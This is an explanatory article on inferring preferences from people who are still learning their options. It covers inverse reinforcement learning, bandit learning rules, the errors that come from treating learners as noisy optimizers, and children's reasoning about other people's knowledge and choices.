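# Inferring preferences from people who are still learning their environment

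## What does it mean to infer preferences from someone who is still learning?

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists study it as revealed preference, and computer scientists study it as inverse reinforcement learning. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question to 1964, when the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether one could recover an optimal controller's objective from its behavior. Most methods since then assume that the person already knows the options and errs only at random, which does not fit people who are new to a place, a job or a menu.

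Suppose a woman moves to a town with a bakery café, a harbour café and a station café. An app on her phone records where she has lunch, but not how the food tastes. Over thirty lunches, she goes to the bakery twenty times, the harbour café six times and the station café four times. She probably likes the bakery best, but the other numbers are harder to interpret. Perhaps she dislikes the station café, or perhaps she ate there in her first week because she had not yet found the other two. If her six harbour lunches are her most recent, she may have just found the café where she will eat for years.

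The woman is the demonstrator, who makes the choices, and the app is the observer, which has to infer her preferences from them. She is also a learner, meaning a demonstrator who does not yet know what the options are worth or how the environment works.

### Two kinds of ignorance

A newcomer may not know basic facts about her environment, such as that the harbour café exists, that it opens on Mondays, or how long the walk takes. Her preference may be settled, but a false belief can keep her from choosing what she prefers. An observer who wants to know what she likes must then also work out what she believed.

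She may also not know her own tastes, in which case the observer is trying to infer preferences that she has yet to discover. If she has never eaten smoked eel, she can't learn from a map or timetable whether she likes it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2019) gives the example of someone who tries different arrangements of a desk to see what works, while a robot watches and tries to help. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) describes a film service whose user samples a range of genres before finding that thrillers suit them best.

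The simplest models do not distinguish learning about the environment from learning about one's own tastes. A diner's disappointing lunch may come from a bad cook or from her dislike of eel, but in either case the models treat the café's average worth to her as a number she does not know. They assume that this number exists from the start and stays fixed while she learns it.

### Rewards, policies and bandits

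A reward function represents preferences formally by assigning each outcome or action a number for how good it is for the demonstrator. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines inverse reinforcement learning as the attempt to infer the reward function from the policy. An action generally also changes the situation the demonstrator will face next, so its value includes the rewards that can follow it, with later rewards usually counting for less.

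Choosing where to have lunch is simpler, because today's choice does not change which cafés are available tomorrow. Problems of this kind are called bandit problems, after the slot machine. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) describes the standard version, in which a machine has several arms and each arm pays a random amount from its own fixed distribution. The player does not know the distributions, but pulls one arm per round and sees what it pays.

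The gap of an arm is how much worse it is, on average, than the best one. Regret is the reward lost by not choosing the best arm from the start, and it is the sum of each arm's gap times the number of times the player pulled it. Suppose the bakery is worth 0.8 per lunch to the newcomer, the harbour 0.6 and the station 0.3. The harbour's gap is then 0.2 and the station's is 0.5, so her expected regret over the thirty lunches is 6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 3.2, or about 0.11 per lunch. If that average shrinks towards zero as the number of lunches grows, she is a no-regret learner.

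Some of the loss came from exploration, which means choosing an option, deliberately or at random, in order to learn rather than because it looks best now. Her first lunch at the station may have been exploration, in which case it isn't evidence that she expected to enjoy it.

### Choices as evidence

Ramachandran and Amir put the inference into the form of Bayes' rule in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007):

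P(reward | choices) ∝ P(choices | reward) × P(reward)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible each reward function seemed before the observer saw any choices. The middle term, the likelihood, is how probable the observed choices would be if that reward function were the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the observer's updated probability for each reward function. The psychological assumptions are all in the likelihood, which describes how a person with given preferences would behave.

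The usual likelihood is Boltzmann choice:

P(action) = exp(β × value of action) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all actions

The constant β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option. If two cafés are worth 1 and 0, she picks the better one half the time when β is 0, 73% of the time when β is 1, and more than 99% of the time when β is 5. She is a noisy optimizer who knows what the options are worth but sometimes picks the worse one, more often when the difference in value is small.

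An observer might start out thinking it equally likely that the bakery is worth 1 and the harbour 0, or the reverse. With β at 1, each bakery lunch multiplies the odds in favour of the bakery by about 2.7, and each harbour lunch divides them by the same amount. After three bakery lunches and one harbour lunch, the odds are about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%. The order of the lunches doesn't affect this figure.

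Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the demonstrator follows a stationary policy, one that does not change with time or with what has happened so far. The likelihood of a whole history is therefore the product of the likelihoods of the single choices. The demonstrator may have learned the policy earlier, as long as the learning is over. They also require that the demonstrator be trying to collect as much reward as possible, which excludes, in their example, a kind of random explorer. A newcomer in her first weeks is still learning, so she breaks the first condition and quite possibly the second. An observer who applies the formula to her anyway is using a misspecified model. Because the model's form is wrong, more data may not correct the answer.

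Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Boltzmann choice by itself describes someone who acts imperfectly on the true values, not someone who is learning or exploring. To model a learner with it, they replace the true rewards with the learner's current estimate of them and assume that the estimate approaches the truth over time.

### What the observer sees, and five rules for learning

The newcomer picks today's café based on all her earlier lunches, including how they tasted, but the app sees only the list of cafés she visited. Research on this problem usually assumes the same imbalance. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, call the task of recovering the arms' average rewards from the sequence of pulls alone the "inverse bandit" problem. Not seeing the rewards makes the likelihood harder to compute, because the observer has to average over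 all the good and bad meals the learner might have had. The likelihood also depends on the rule she uses to choose her next café based on past meals, and five such rules recur in the literature.

A greedy learner tries every option once, then always picks the one with the best average so far. As *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) explains, one unlucky first meal at the best café can put its average below those of the others, so the learner never goes back. Regret in that case grows in proportion to time.

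An epsilon-greedy learner usually picks its current favourite, but with a small probability ε it picks an option at random. With ε at 0.1 and three cafés, the formula in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives the current favourite a 93% chance and each of the others about 3%. If ε never falls, the learner will still choose some lunches at random after years in the town.

Win-stay-lose-shift needs almost no memory. The learner returns to the same option after a good result and switches to a random other option after a bad one. Chan and colleagues point out that such a learner keeps choosing inferior options a fixed share of the time, because even the best option sometimes gives a bad result.

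Under the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, the learner adds a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and picks the option with the highest total. In the standard form that Guo and colleagues use, the bonus is √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and n is the number of times the learner has tried the option. Over thirty lunches, a café's bonus is about 2.6 after one visit, 1.3 after four and 0.65 after sixteen. A neglected café gradually becomes worth trying again because the bonuses of the cafés the learner does visit shrink.

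Thompson sampling uses chance more selectively. The learner keeps a probability distribution over what each option is worth, draws one possible set of values from it, and picks the option that would be best if those values were true. She therefore chooses each option with exactly the probability that it is the best one, given what she has seen, as *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014) explains. William Thompson proposed the rule in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments, and technology companies began using it in the 2000s, according to *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026).

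Some of these rules serve the learner much better than others. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) reports ten thousand simulated runs of the greedy rule and Thompson sampling on a three-armed bandit, each a thousand rounds long. The greedy rule sometimes got stuck on a poor arm, while Thompson sampling ended on the best arm in the vast majority of runs. Under both UCB and Thompson sampling, regret grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds when the gaps between the arms' average rewards are fixed. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) contrasts this with epsilon-greedy, under which regret grows much faster if ε is fixed.

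What an observer can infer from a choice depends on the rule the learner follows. Suppose the newcomer eats at the bakery on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and at the harbour on Thursday. If the observer assumes she is a noisy optimizer, Thursday's choice is weak evidence that she likes the harbour. If she follows win-stay-lose-shift, her two returns to the bakery show that Monday's and Tuesday's lunches were good, and her switch shows that Wednesday's was bad. The switch is no evidence about the harbour. If p is the chance that a bakery lunch pleases her, the likelihood of this sequence is proportional to p × p × (1 − p), and an observer who began with every value of p equally likely would now put the average at 0.6. Under UCB, the Thursday visit might mean only that she had not tried the harbour for a while.

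### Why perfect choices reveal little

The observer can't learn how much the newcomer values the harbour by waiting until she knows the town. After two months she does know it, and she goes to the bakery every day, but she would do the same whether the harbour was worth 0.79 to her or 0.1. Guo and colleagues note that this difficulty is especially acute in bandits, where optimal choices give no information about the inferior arms except that they are inferior.

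Researchers recognised from the beginning that, in general, a reward function is not identifiable from optimal behaviour, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it uniquely. Cao and colleagues give two extreme cases. A reward function that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour. And if the observer has found the single best action in each situation, any positive reward for that action, with zero for all the others, also fits. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves behaviour unchanged. That ambiguity is fairly harmless because it affects only the units. Ambiguity is damaging when two substantively different sets of preferences lead to the same best action in every situation the observer has seen.

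Bayes' rule represents the ambiguity but does not remove it. Ramachandran and Amir argue for a probability distribution over reward functions because a typical problem contains too little information to determine a single answer. If the demonstrator never errs, reward functions that predict the same choices keep their prior relative odds, however many choices are recorded.

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the inferred preferences. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of behaviour, it causes no problems if the inferred rewards are used in the environment they came from, but that no such guarantee holds in a new environment. An app that only has to predict where the newcomer will eat lunch tomorrow can answer "bakery". If the bakery closes, the app has no grounds for recommending the harbour over the station. But the closure would provide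 new evidence, because she would have to choose between those two. Similarly, Cao and colleagues prove that a noisy optimizer's behaviour in two sufficiently different environments with the same rewards can determine those rewards up to a constant.

Random errors also help the observer infer preferences. If a Boltzmann chooser with β equal to 1 goes to the bakery 60% of the time, the harbour café 30% and the station café 10%, the bakery must be worth log(60/30), or 0.69, more than the harbour, and log(60/10), or 1.79, more than the station. The observer cannot recover the overall level, because adding the same amount to every café's value would not change her choices. (When actions also affect later situations, one number for every possible situation stays undetermined.) The observer learns these differences only from her lunches at the lesser cafés, so the estimates are only as good as the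 assumption about why she ate there. If the observer does not know β, they can recover only the ratios between the differences.

A learner also eats at the lesser cafés, and she needs fewer visits to give up on a terrible café than on one that is nearly as good as her favourite. Her choices before she settles into a routine may therefore tell us how much she likes the lesser cafés, which we can't learn from the routine itself.

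The computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning to artificial intelligence in 1998. As Ramachandran and Amir restate it, the task was to determine the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. Russell also asked at the outset whether one could determine the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (quoted by Guo and colleagues). Much of the later work assumed that the demonstrator was an expert who had finished learning.

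## What goes wrong when a learner is treated as a noisy optimizer?

A noisy optimizer's choices are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A learner's next choice, however, depends on how her earlier choices turned out, and, as Chan and colleagues point out, the distribution behind her choices changes as she learns. An observer who ignores this may infer the right preferences with far too much confidence, or may infer the wrong ones.

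### Five lunches at two cafés

Suppose a man moves to a village with two cafés, A and B. He has lunch at B on Monday and at A on the next four days. An app records where he ate but not how he liked it. Before the first lunch, the app gives each café an even chance of being the better one for him.

The app's designers assumed that people know which café is better and choose it 90% of the time. If A is better, the man made one error and four correct choices, and the probability of his record is 0.1 × 0.9⁴. If B is better, the probability is 0.9 × 0.1⁴. The odds that A is better are therefore 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1, which is a probability of 99.9%.

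His sister sees the same list, but she knows that he follows win-stay-lose-shift. She assumes that each lunch either pleases him (a reward of 1) or doesn't (0), and that each café has its own fixed chance of pleasing him. At the start, she considers every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. He left B after one lunch, so that lunch was a failure. He went back to A three times, so his first three lunches there were successes. She can't tell how the fourth one went until she sees where he eats next.

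If every value of a chance was equally likely at first, then after s successes and f failures its distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), whose density at p is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. For café A this is Beta(4, 1), with an average of 0.8, and for café B it is Beta(1, 2), with an average of 0.33. To compare the cafés, the sister takes each possible value a for café A, multiplies its density, 4a³, by the probability that B's value is lower, 2a − a², and adds up the results:

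P(A is better) = ∫₀¹ 4a³(2a − a²) da = 8/5 − 2/3 = 14/15

So she is 93% sure that A is the better café, which leaves a 1 in 15 chance that she is wrong. The app also picks A, but its estimate of that chance is 1 in 730. If she is right about how he chooses, then among many people who choose the same way and have the same record, one in fifteen would be better off at B, nearly fifty times as many as the app's estimate implies.

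The app does worse if the man eats at A four times and then at B. Its answer is still 99.9%, because it ignores the order. His sister infers three successes and then a failure at A, and learns nothing about B. Her distributions are Beta(4, 2) for A and the original uniform one for B, so the probability that A is better is only 2/3.

The app wrongly counts each return to A as a new judgement by someone who knows both cafés. In the original record, the man had eaten at B only once.

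### Errors that last

A noisy optimizer who picks the worse café on Monday is no more likely to pick it on Tuesday as a result, so over a long record her errors make up a predictable share of her choices. Chan and colleagues call a learner's errors "stateful and self-reinforcing". These errors depend on the learner's experience so far, and a mistaken choice can keep the learner from having the experience that would correct it.

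The greedy learner, who always picks the option with the best average so far, is the extreme case. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, describe the classic example, in which pay-offs are 0 or 1 and the learner has tried each of two options once. If the better option paid 0 and the worse one paid 1, the learner will always choose the worse one, because its average can fall but never reach 0, while the better one's average stays at 0. Suppose a greedy newcomer enjoys café B 80% of the time and café A 60%. The chance of disliking the first visit to B and enjoying the first visit to A is 0.2 × 0.6, so at least 12% of such newcomers will keep returning to the worse café.

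A longer record doesn't help the app here. Each further lunch at A multiplies the app's odds that A is better by nine, so after one lunch at B and twenty-nine at A, it assigns that a probability close to 1. But a greedy learner who has had a bad first lunch at B and a good one at A will have every later lunch at A. Someone who knew the rule and those two results, and who started with the sister's uniform distributions, would put the probability that A is better at 5/6 after two lunches and leave it there after thirty.

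Observing more people doesn't necessarily help either. Banihashem and colleagues study customers who arrive one after another, see the results of everyone before them, and make several choices each. They have some reason to experiment, because what they learn early can improve their own later choices. Even so, the paper proves that, with positive probability, they give up on the better of two options after a limited number of tries. An observer who pools the customers' records can't assume that the errors will average out, because all the customers relied on the same early results.

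Learners can form biased beliefs about an option even if they only try it less often after bad results, rather than giving it up. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) analyses the "hot stove effect", in which learners correct their overestimates but not their underestimates, because they avoid whatever they think is bad. In Denrell's example, an option pays 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. On average, a first average of +1 then shrinks to 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. Over all learners, the final average is −0.14 instead of 0, and 59% finish below zero.

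These learners do their arithmetic correctly, but the way they sample biases the result. Denrell proves that the simple average is biased downward, whatever the distribution of pay-offs, whenever a better first impression leads to a larger second sample. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) describes the same bias in averages of the data that bandit algorithms collect.

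The observer inherits this bias, because a learner acts on what they believe. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, argue that without further information an observer can recover only the learner's beliefs about the rewards from the choices, and that these beliefs may differ from the true values. If someone rarely eats at B, the observer can infer that he currently thinks little of it, but not whether he would like it if he knew it better.

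The evidence for the hot stove effect in people is mixed. Denrell considers the experimental support good, but Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the simplest version of the effect, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *The road not taken*, gave about 600 people a choice between two bags of coloured balls that were identical. The first 16 draws, twelve from one bag and four from the other, led participants on average to believe that the bags differed. Over the next 84 draws, which they chose freely, they took the supposedly better bag between 54% and 60% of the time, depending on the group. An observer who fitted Boltzmann choice with β = 1 to a 60–40 split would infer that the identical bags differed in value by log(60/40), or about 0.41.

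By the end, the false belief had largely disappeared among people who played to win points. But those who played to avoid losing points, when losses were rare, still thought on average that the chance of drawing the common colour differed by 7 percentage points between the bags.

### Curiosity and ignorance

Early choices can mislead an observer even when the learner has had no bad luck, because the learner may be choosing an option to find out about it. Rich and Gureckis measured this by asking 101 people to play a beekeeper who decides whether to harvest honey from each hive. Harvesting from friendly bees earned them two cents, and harvesting from dangerous bees cost them ten. One group learned which kind of bee lived in a hive whether or not they harvested, while the other group could find out only by harvesting.

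Both groups had the same hives and payoffs, but in the first sixteen rounds the people who had to harvest in order to learn harvested more. They probably did so only to get information, but an observer who took them for noisy optimizers would conclude that they minded stings less than the other group did.

By the last sixteen rounds, these same people harvested from friendly hives less often than the other group did. In a final test they chose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the other group. A bee was dangerous only if it had two particular features together, such as a striped body and double wings, but many people in this group had settled on a rule that used only one of them. A person who avoids all striped bees also avoids some friendly ones, and never gets the honey that would show the rule is wrong. The observer would now infer that this person dislikes some of the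 friendly hives.

### What an observer learns from five choices

Chan and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much the wrong model of a learner harms inference. Their learners chose among four arms, each of which gave a reward of 1 with its own fixed probability and 0 otherwise. Every combination of the four probabilities was equally likely at the start. The observer saw five choices but none of the rewards, then computed a distribution over the four probabilities.

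The observer did this once with the correct model of how the learner chose, and once assuming that the learner was a noisy optimizer who already knew the best arm and picked it except for occasional random choices. The score is the logarithm of the density that the observer's final distribution gives to the true probabilities. The prior is uniform with density 1, so an observer who learned nothing would score 0.

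| How the learner chose | Score with the correct model | Score with the noisy-optimizer model |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |

(The upper credible limit rule is a relative of UCB with added randomness, which researchers have used to model people. The Gittins index rule is the best possible one for a learner who values early rewards more than late ones.)

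A negative score means that the observer gives the truth less weight after seeing the choices than before. With epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling and the upper credible limit, an observer with the noisy-optimizer model would have done better to ignore the five choices. The correct model can also mislead in a single unlucky case, but its expected score over all the cases that the prior allows can't be negative.

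The app at the two cafés can do this badly too. After four lunches at A and then one at B, it gives a probability of 729/730 that A is better, but A is better in only two out of three such cases. Its average score is 2/3 × log(729/730) + 1/3 × log(1/730), or about −2.2. It would have done better by keeping its initial probability of 1/2 for each café, which scores log(1/2), or about −0.69.

An observer with the correct model of the learner scored 1.55 on five choices by a real noisy optimizer but only 0.02 on five by a Thompson sampler, because the Thompson sampler's choices contain almost no information about the arms. A Thompson sampler that knows nothing about four arms begins by choosing among them at random. An observer with the noisy-optimizer model treats these near-random choices as informed ones and draws strong conclusions from them. The model misleads the observer less when the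 learner follows win-stay-lose-shift, because that learner repeats a choice only after a good result, so the arms chosen most often tend to be good.

The learners in this simulation followed textbook rules, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to the rule a real person uses. The record was also very short, so the learner had little time to settle. Still, the observer learned less from every learner's choices under the noisy-optimizer model than under the correct one. In most of the paper's simulations of machine assistance, a helper that treated the learner as a noisy optimizer left the learner worse off than having no helper.

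### When the error is mild

The error matters less if the learner soon settles on the best option and the record is long. Suppose a newcomer splits his first ten lunches evenly between A and B while learning about them, then eats at A every day. After thirty lunches the count is 25 to 5, and after a hundred it is 95 to 5. An observer who treats him as a noisy optimizer will correctly conclude that he prefers A. Chan and colleagues prove that simple counting finds the best option in the long run whenever the demonstrator chooses it most often.

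This gets the ranking right but not the size of the preference. Under Boltzmann choice with β equal to 1, a count of 25 to 5 implies a difference in value of log(25/5), or 1.6. At 95 to 5 the difference is 2.9, and at 995 to 5 it is 5.3. The app infers a stronger preference the longer it observes the man, even though his tastes have not changed.

A long record may also fail to help when the task is more complicated than choosing a café. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated a learner moving around a grid of 25 squares, where moves sometimes slipped sideways. Two squares gave rewards, each worth a whole number from 0 to 4, so there were 25 possible reward functions, and the observer began by assigning each a probability of 4%. The learner improved its estimates of the value of each move after every journey, but the observer assumed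 that it followed a fixed Boltzmann policy. After 181 journeys, the observer's probability for the true reward function averaged barely above 4%.

When Giles and Chan had the observer judge each journey on its own, the inference was worst for the earliest journeys and improved as the learner settled. The later journeys did not correct the overall inference, probably because a misleading early journey counts as much as a later one and can take many good ones to outweigh. Giles and Chan note that this supports the common approach of letting people practise a task before recording them.

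If the record has to include the learning, the observer's model of that learning need not be exact. In the same grid, Giles and Chan varied how far the learner relied on the rewards that followed a move rather than on its own earlier estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar pattern for other kinds of error, such as short-sighted planning. Assuming Boltzmann choice badly harmed the inference, but an observer who assumed the right type of error with the wrong details often did much better.

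## How do children and adults judge the choices of someone who does not know the options?

People infer one another's preferences from choices every day, and they seem to allow for the chooser's inexperience even without training in statistics. If a friend orders smoked eel for the first time, few of us would conclude that she likes it. Psychologists have studied how people make this allowance and how early in life they begin to do so.

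In *The naïve utility calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that, from an early age, people assume others choose whatever gives them the most reward after subtracting the cost in effort, time or attention. They call the theory naïve because it describes how ordinary people think others decide, which may differ from how others really decide.

### Reward minus cost

In the simplest version, the utility U of taking the actions A to reach the outcome S is the reward of the outcome minus the cost of the actions:

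U(S, A) = R(S) − C(A)

Suppose a man who knows both fruits well walks past the kiwis to get an orange two minutes further on, and count each minute of walking as one unit of cost. If he chose the higher utility, then R(orange) − C(orange) is at least as large as R(kiwi) − C(kiwi). Rearranging gives

R(orange) − R(kiwi) ≥ C(orange) − C(kiwi) = 2

so the orange is worth at least two units more to him than the kiwi. If he had taken the kiwi, an observer could conclude only that the orange is worth at most two units more. He might still like oranges better, but not enough to walk for one. A costly choice is therefore stronger evidence of a preference than a convenient one.

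The theory also allows for mistakes. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues assume Boltzmann choice among plans, with utility in place of value, and use Bayes' rule to infer the rewards and costs. Suppose the observer initially thinks the orange is equally likely to be worth four units more than the kiwi or exactly the same. With β at 1, the man would walk to the orange 88% of the time if it were worth four units more and 12% of the time if the two were worth the same. If he does walk to it, the observer becomes 88% sure that the orange is worth four units more.

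By the age of five, children can consider how hard each option is to get when they infer what someone prefers. In *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015), Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues ran four experiments with 96 five- and six-year-olds. In one of them, a puppet took crackers rather than cookies when both were equally far away, but took cookies when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet chose each food once, the children said that it preferred crackers, which it had chosen when the distances were equal.

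Children could also use a puppet's known preferences to infer how hard an action was for it. One puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and another liked them equally. When the crackers were on a high box and the cookies were on a low one, both puppets took cookies. When children were asked which puppet couldn't climb, they picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither had tried to climb.

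Simpler forms of this reasoning appear much earlier. In a study described in *The naïve utility calculus*, 20-month-olds watched someone pull three toy frogs in a row from a box. They inferred that the person preferred frogs if the box held mostly ducks, but not if it held mostly frogs. The paper attributes this to the effort of finding frogs among ducks. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* (2024) cites evidence that ten-month-olds infer how much a character values a goal from the effort it will make to reach it, such as how steep a hill it will climb.

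Researchers have tested the theory's numerical predictions with adults. In one task, a character crosses a map with two kinds of terrain and may pick up one of two packages on the way, or neither. People judge from the path how tiring each terrain is and how much each package is worth. An earlier conference paper, also called *The naïve utility calculus* (2015), reports that the model fits people's judgements better than simpler models that infer only the character's goal.

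### When the chooser has to guess

The man with the orange knew what both fruits tasted like and how far away they were. Someone who doesn't know can act only on an estimate, so the theory replaces each quantity with its expected value:

E[U(S, A)] = E[R(S)] − E[C(A)]

E is the average over everything the person thinks possible, weighted by how likely they think each possibility is. Experience narrows the range of possibilities and usually brings the average closer to the truth.

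Suppose the man has never tasted either fruit. He guesses that an orange is worth about 6 to him and a kiwi about 3, though he is very unsure of both numbers, so he walks the extra two minutes for the orange. It turns out to be worth 2, and the kiwi would have been worth 5. His walk shows only that he expected the orange to be at least two units better. An observer who assumed the man had tasted both fruits would conclude that he values the orange at least two units more than the kiwi, when he values it three units less.

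If he also didn't know that the orange was further away, his choice shows only that he expected to like it at least as much as the kiwi.

Even these conclusions assume that he wanted the fruit for its taste. The formula has no term for what he might learn from the first bite, unless the observer counts learning as part of the reward. For instance, a learner who follows the UCB rule may pick the fruit with the lower expected reward because he is less certain about it.

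The theory predicts two differences between people who know the options and people who don't. One is that people who know the options should be happier with their choices on average. Suppose each of two fruits has an independent, even chance of being delicious or nasty to a given person, and everyone has to take one. Someone who knows both fruits gets a nasty one only if both are nasty, which happens a quarter of the time. Someone who knows neither picks blindly and gets a nasty one half the time.

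Someone who already knows how the fruits taste should also change their mind less, because a bite teaches them nothing new and gives them no reason to switch. Someone who doesn't know will want to switch after a nasty bite, since the other fruit still has an even chance of being delicious.

An observer can infer people's reactions from their experience, or their experience from their reactions. Suppose an experienced person and a newcomer pick the same kind of fruit, and one says "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!". The probability that the experienced person is pleased and the newcomer is not is 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8. The probability of the reverse is 1/4 × 1/2, or 1/8. If the observer knows who is experienced, the odds are 3 to 1 that this person said "Yum!". If the observer knows only who said what, and each person was equally likely to be the newcomer, the odds are the same that the person who said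 "Yuck!" is the newcomer.

### Rambutans and stairs

In *Beliefs about desires*, Jara-Ettinger, Lydic and colleagues (2015) tested both predictions in both directions with four- and five-year-olds at a children's museum. An experimenter introduced two puppets and two unfamiliar fruits, rambutans and African cucumbers. In the first experiment, one puppet knew what the fruits tasted like and the other had never seen them. Both picked the same fruit and took a bite, and the experimenter reported that one had said "Yum!" and the other "Yuck!". The children had to say which puppet had made each remark.

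All sixteen children answered that the knowledgeable puppet had said "Yum!". If they had thought that a choice always reveals a preference, they would have expected both puppets to be pleased and could only have guessed which one had said it.

*Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities* (Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) reports these four fruit experiments again, with the same samples, and adds three about costs. The experimenter put a tomato at the top of a puppet-sized staircase behind a red door and some corn directly behind a yellow door. She told two puppets which food was behind which door but did not mention the stairs. One puppet peeked behind both doors. Both puppets then chose the tomato, and the children had to say which one really liked tomatoes.

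The puppet that had peeked was willing to climb for a tomato, so it must have preferred tomatoes to corn by enough to justify the climb. The other puppet's choice showed only that it liked tomatoes at least as much as corn. Fourteen of the sixteen children picked the puppet that knew about the stairs.

| What the children knew | What they had to work out | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which puppet had tasted the fruits | Who said "Yum!" and who said "Yuck!" | 16 of 16 |
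| Which puppet had tasted the fruits | Who changed her mind after a bite | 15 of 16 |
| Who said "Yum!" and who said "Yuck!" | Who had never tasted the fruit | 12 of 16, then 12 of 16 in a repeat |
| Who changed her mind after a bite | Who had never tasted the fruit | 13 of 16 |
| Which puppet knew about the stairs | Who really likes tomatoes | 14 of 16 |
| Which puppet took a tomato from the top of the stairs, and which took an identical one without climbing | Who didn't know about the stairs | 14 of 16 |
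| Which puppet saw the stairs after choosing | Who then changed her mind | 13 of 16 |

A child who guessed would be right half the time, or eight times out of sixteen. The children did clearly better than that in every row, although the researchers replaced any who could not remember basic facts of the story.

The children did best when they knew who was experienced and had to predict what happened. They found it harder to work out from a puppet's "Yuck!" that it was ignorant, and two further children in the first group would not answer that question. The evidence is equally strong in both directions in the calculation above, so the difference may arise because young children find it hard to reason backwards.

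The experimenter also told the children that exactly one puppet was ignorant, which is more help than an everyday observer gets. In ordinary life, a person who changes her mind may have known both fruits all along and liked them almost equally. *The naïve utility calculus* points out that people are more likely to waver between options that are close in utility.

### Could simpler rules explain the answers?

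The experiments on changing one's mind are evidence against the possibility that the children just linked good things with good things, such as knowing more with getting the nicer fruit. In those experiments, the children never heard whether either puppet liked its fruit, and switching is neither good nor bad in itself.

In two of the stairs experiments, the children might have picked the puppet that peeked just because it did more. In another, they might have picked the puppet at the red door because the question mentioned that door. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues ran a control version of each experiment that kept these cues but removed the reason for the expected answer. Answers matching the cues fell to nine, ten and eight out of sixteen, close to what guessing would produce.

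With groups this small, none of the three differences between an experiment and its control was statistically significant. Even if three-quarters of children would pick the busier puppet, a sample of sixteen could include only nine who did. Across the three tasks, 41 of 48 children gave the expected answer in the main experiments, while 27 of 48 followed the cue in the controls. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Pooling three different tasks is a rough check, but it suggests that these cues do not explain all of the children's success.

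A more serious alternative is that young children treat ignorance as error. In 1996 experiments by the psychologist Ted Ruffman, children expected someone who had not seen the colour of a hidden sweet to be wrong about it, even though the person might have guessed correctly. A child using this rule would say that the ignorant puppet gets the nasty fruit, regrets its choice and walks into the stairs. These are the expected answers in most of the experiments.

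Jara-Ettinger and colleagues reply with the control version of the first stairs experiment, in which the stairs stood in front of the corn and both puppets again took the tomato. If the children had assumed that the ignorant puppet was wrong about the stairs, they would have inferred that it believed the stairs led to the tomato and wanted it anyway. They should then have named that puppet as the one that really liked tomatoes, but they answered at chance.

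The expected-utility theory also favours the ignorant puppet here, which weakens this reply. The puppet that knew about the stairs might have preferred corn and taken the tomato to avoid the climb. The puppet that did not know had no such reason, so its choice is better evidence of its taste. Adults in an online survey did pick the ignorant puppet. The children did not, which counts against both accounts unless the task was too hard for them. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues argue that it was, because the children had to consider several reasons for the informed puppet's choice, while the main experiment left only one.

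They also compared how well the two accounts fit all the results. When they estimated the children's carelessness from how many had failed the memory questions, the results were over a thousand times more probable under expected utility than under the rule that ignorance means error. When they instead used the level of carelessness that gave each account its best fit, the ratio fell to 12. The evidence still favours expected utility, but how strongly depends heavily on how inattentive the children are assumed to have been.

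The adults' answer also shows that ignorance does not always make a choice less informative. When someone does not know about a cost, it cannot have influenced the decision. If a newcomer keeps going to the harbour café without knowing that it charges more than the bakery, her choices are better evidence of which food she prefers than those of a regular who is trying to save money.

### Paying to find out

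An observer of a learner also has to recognise when a choice is an attempt to learn. In *In Pursuit of Knowledge*, Aboody, Zhou and Jara-Ettinger (2021) asked whether preschoolers expect others to weigh the value of information against the effort of getting it. If people look only when the information is worth the effort to them, then someone who doesn't look when looking is easy probably knows the answer already, and someone who makes a great effort to look must badly want to know. An observer learns much less when someone doesn't look because it is difficult, or looks when it is easy.

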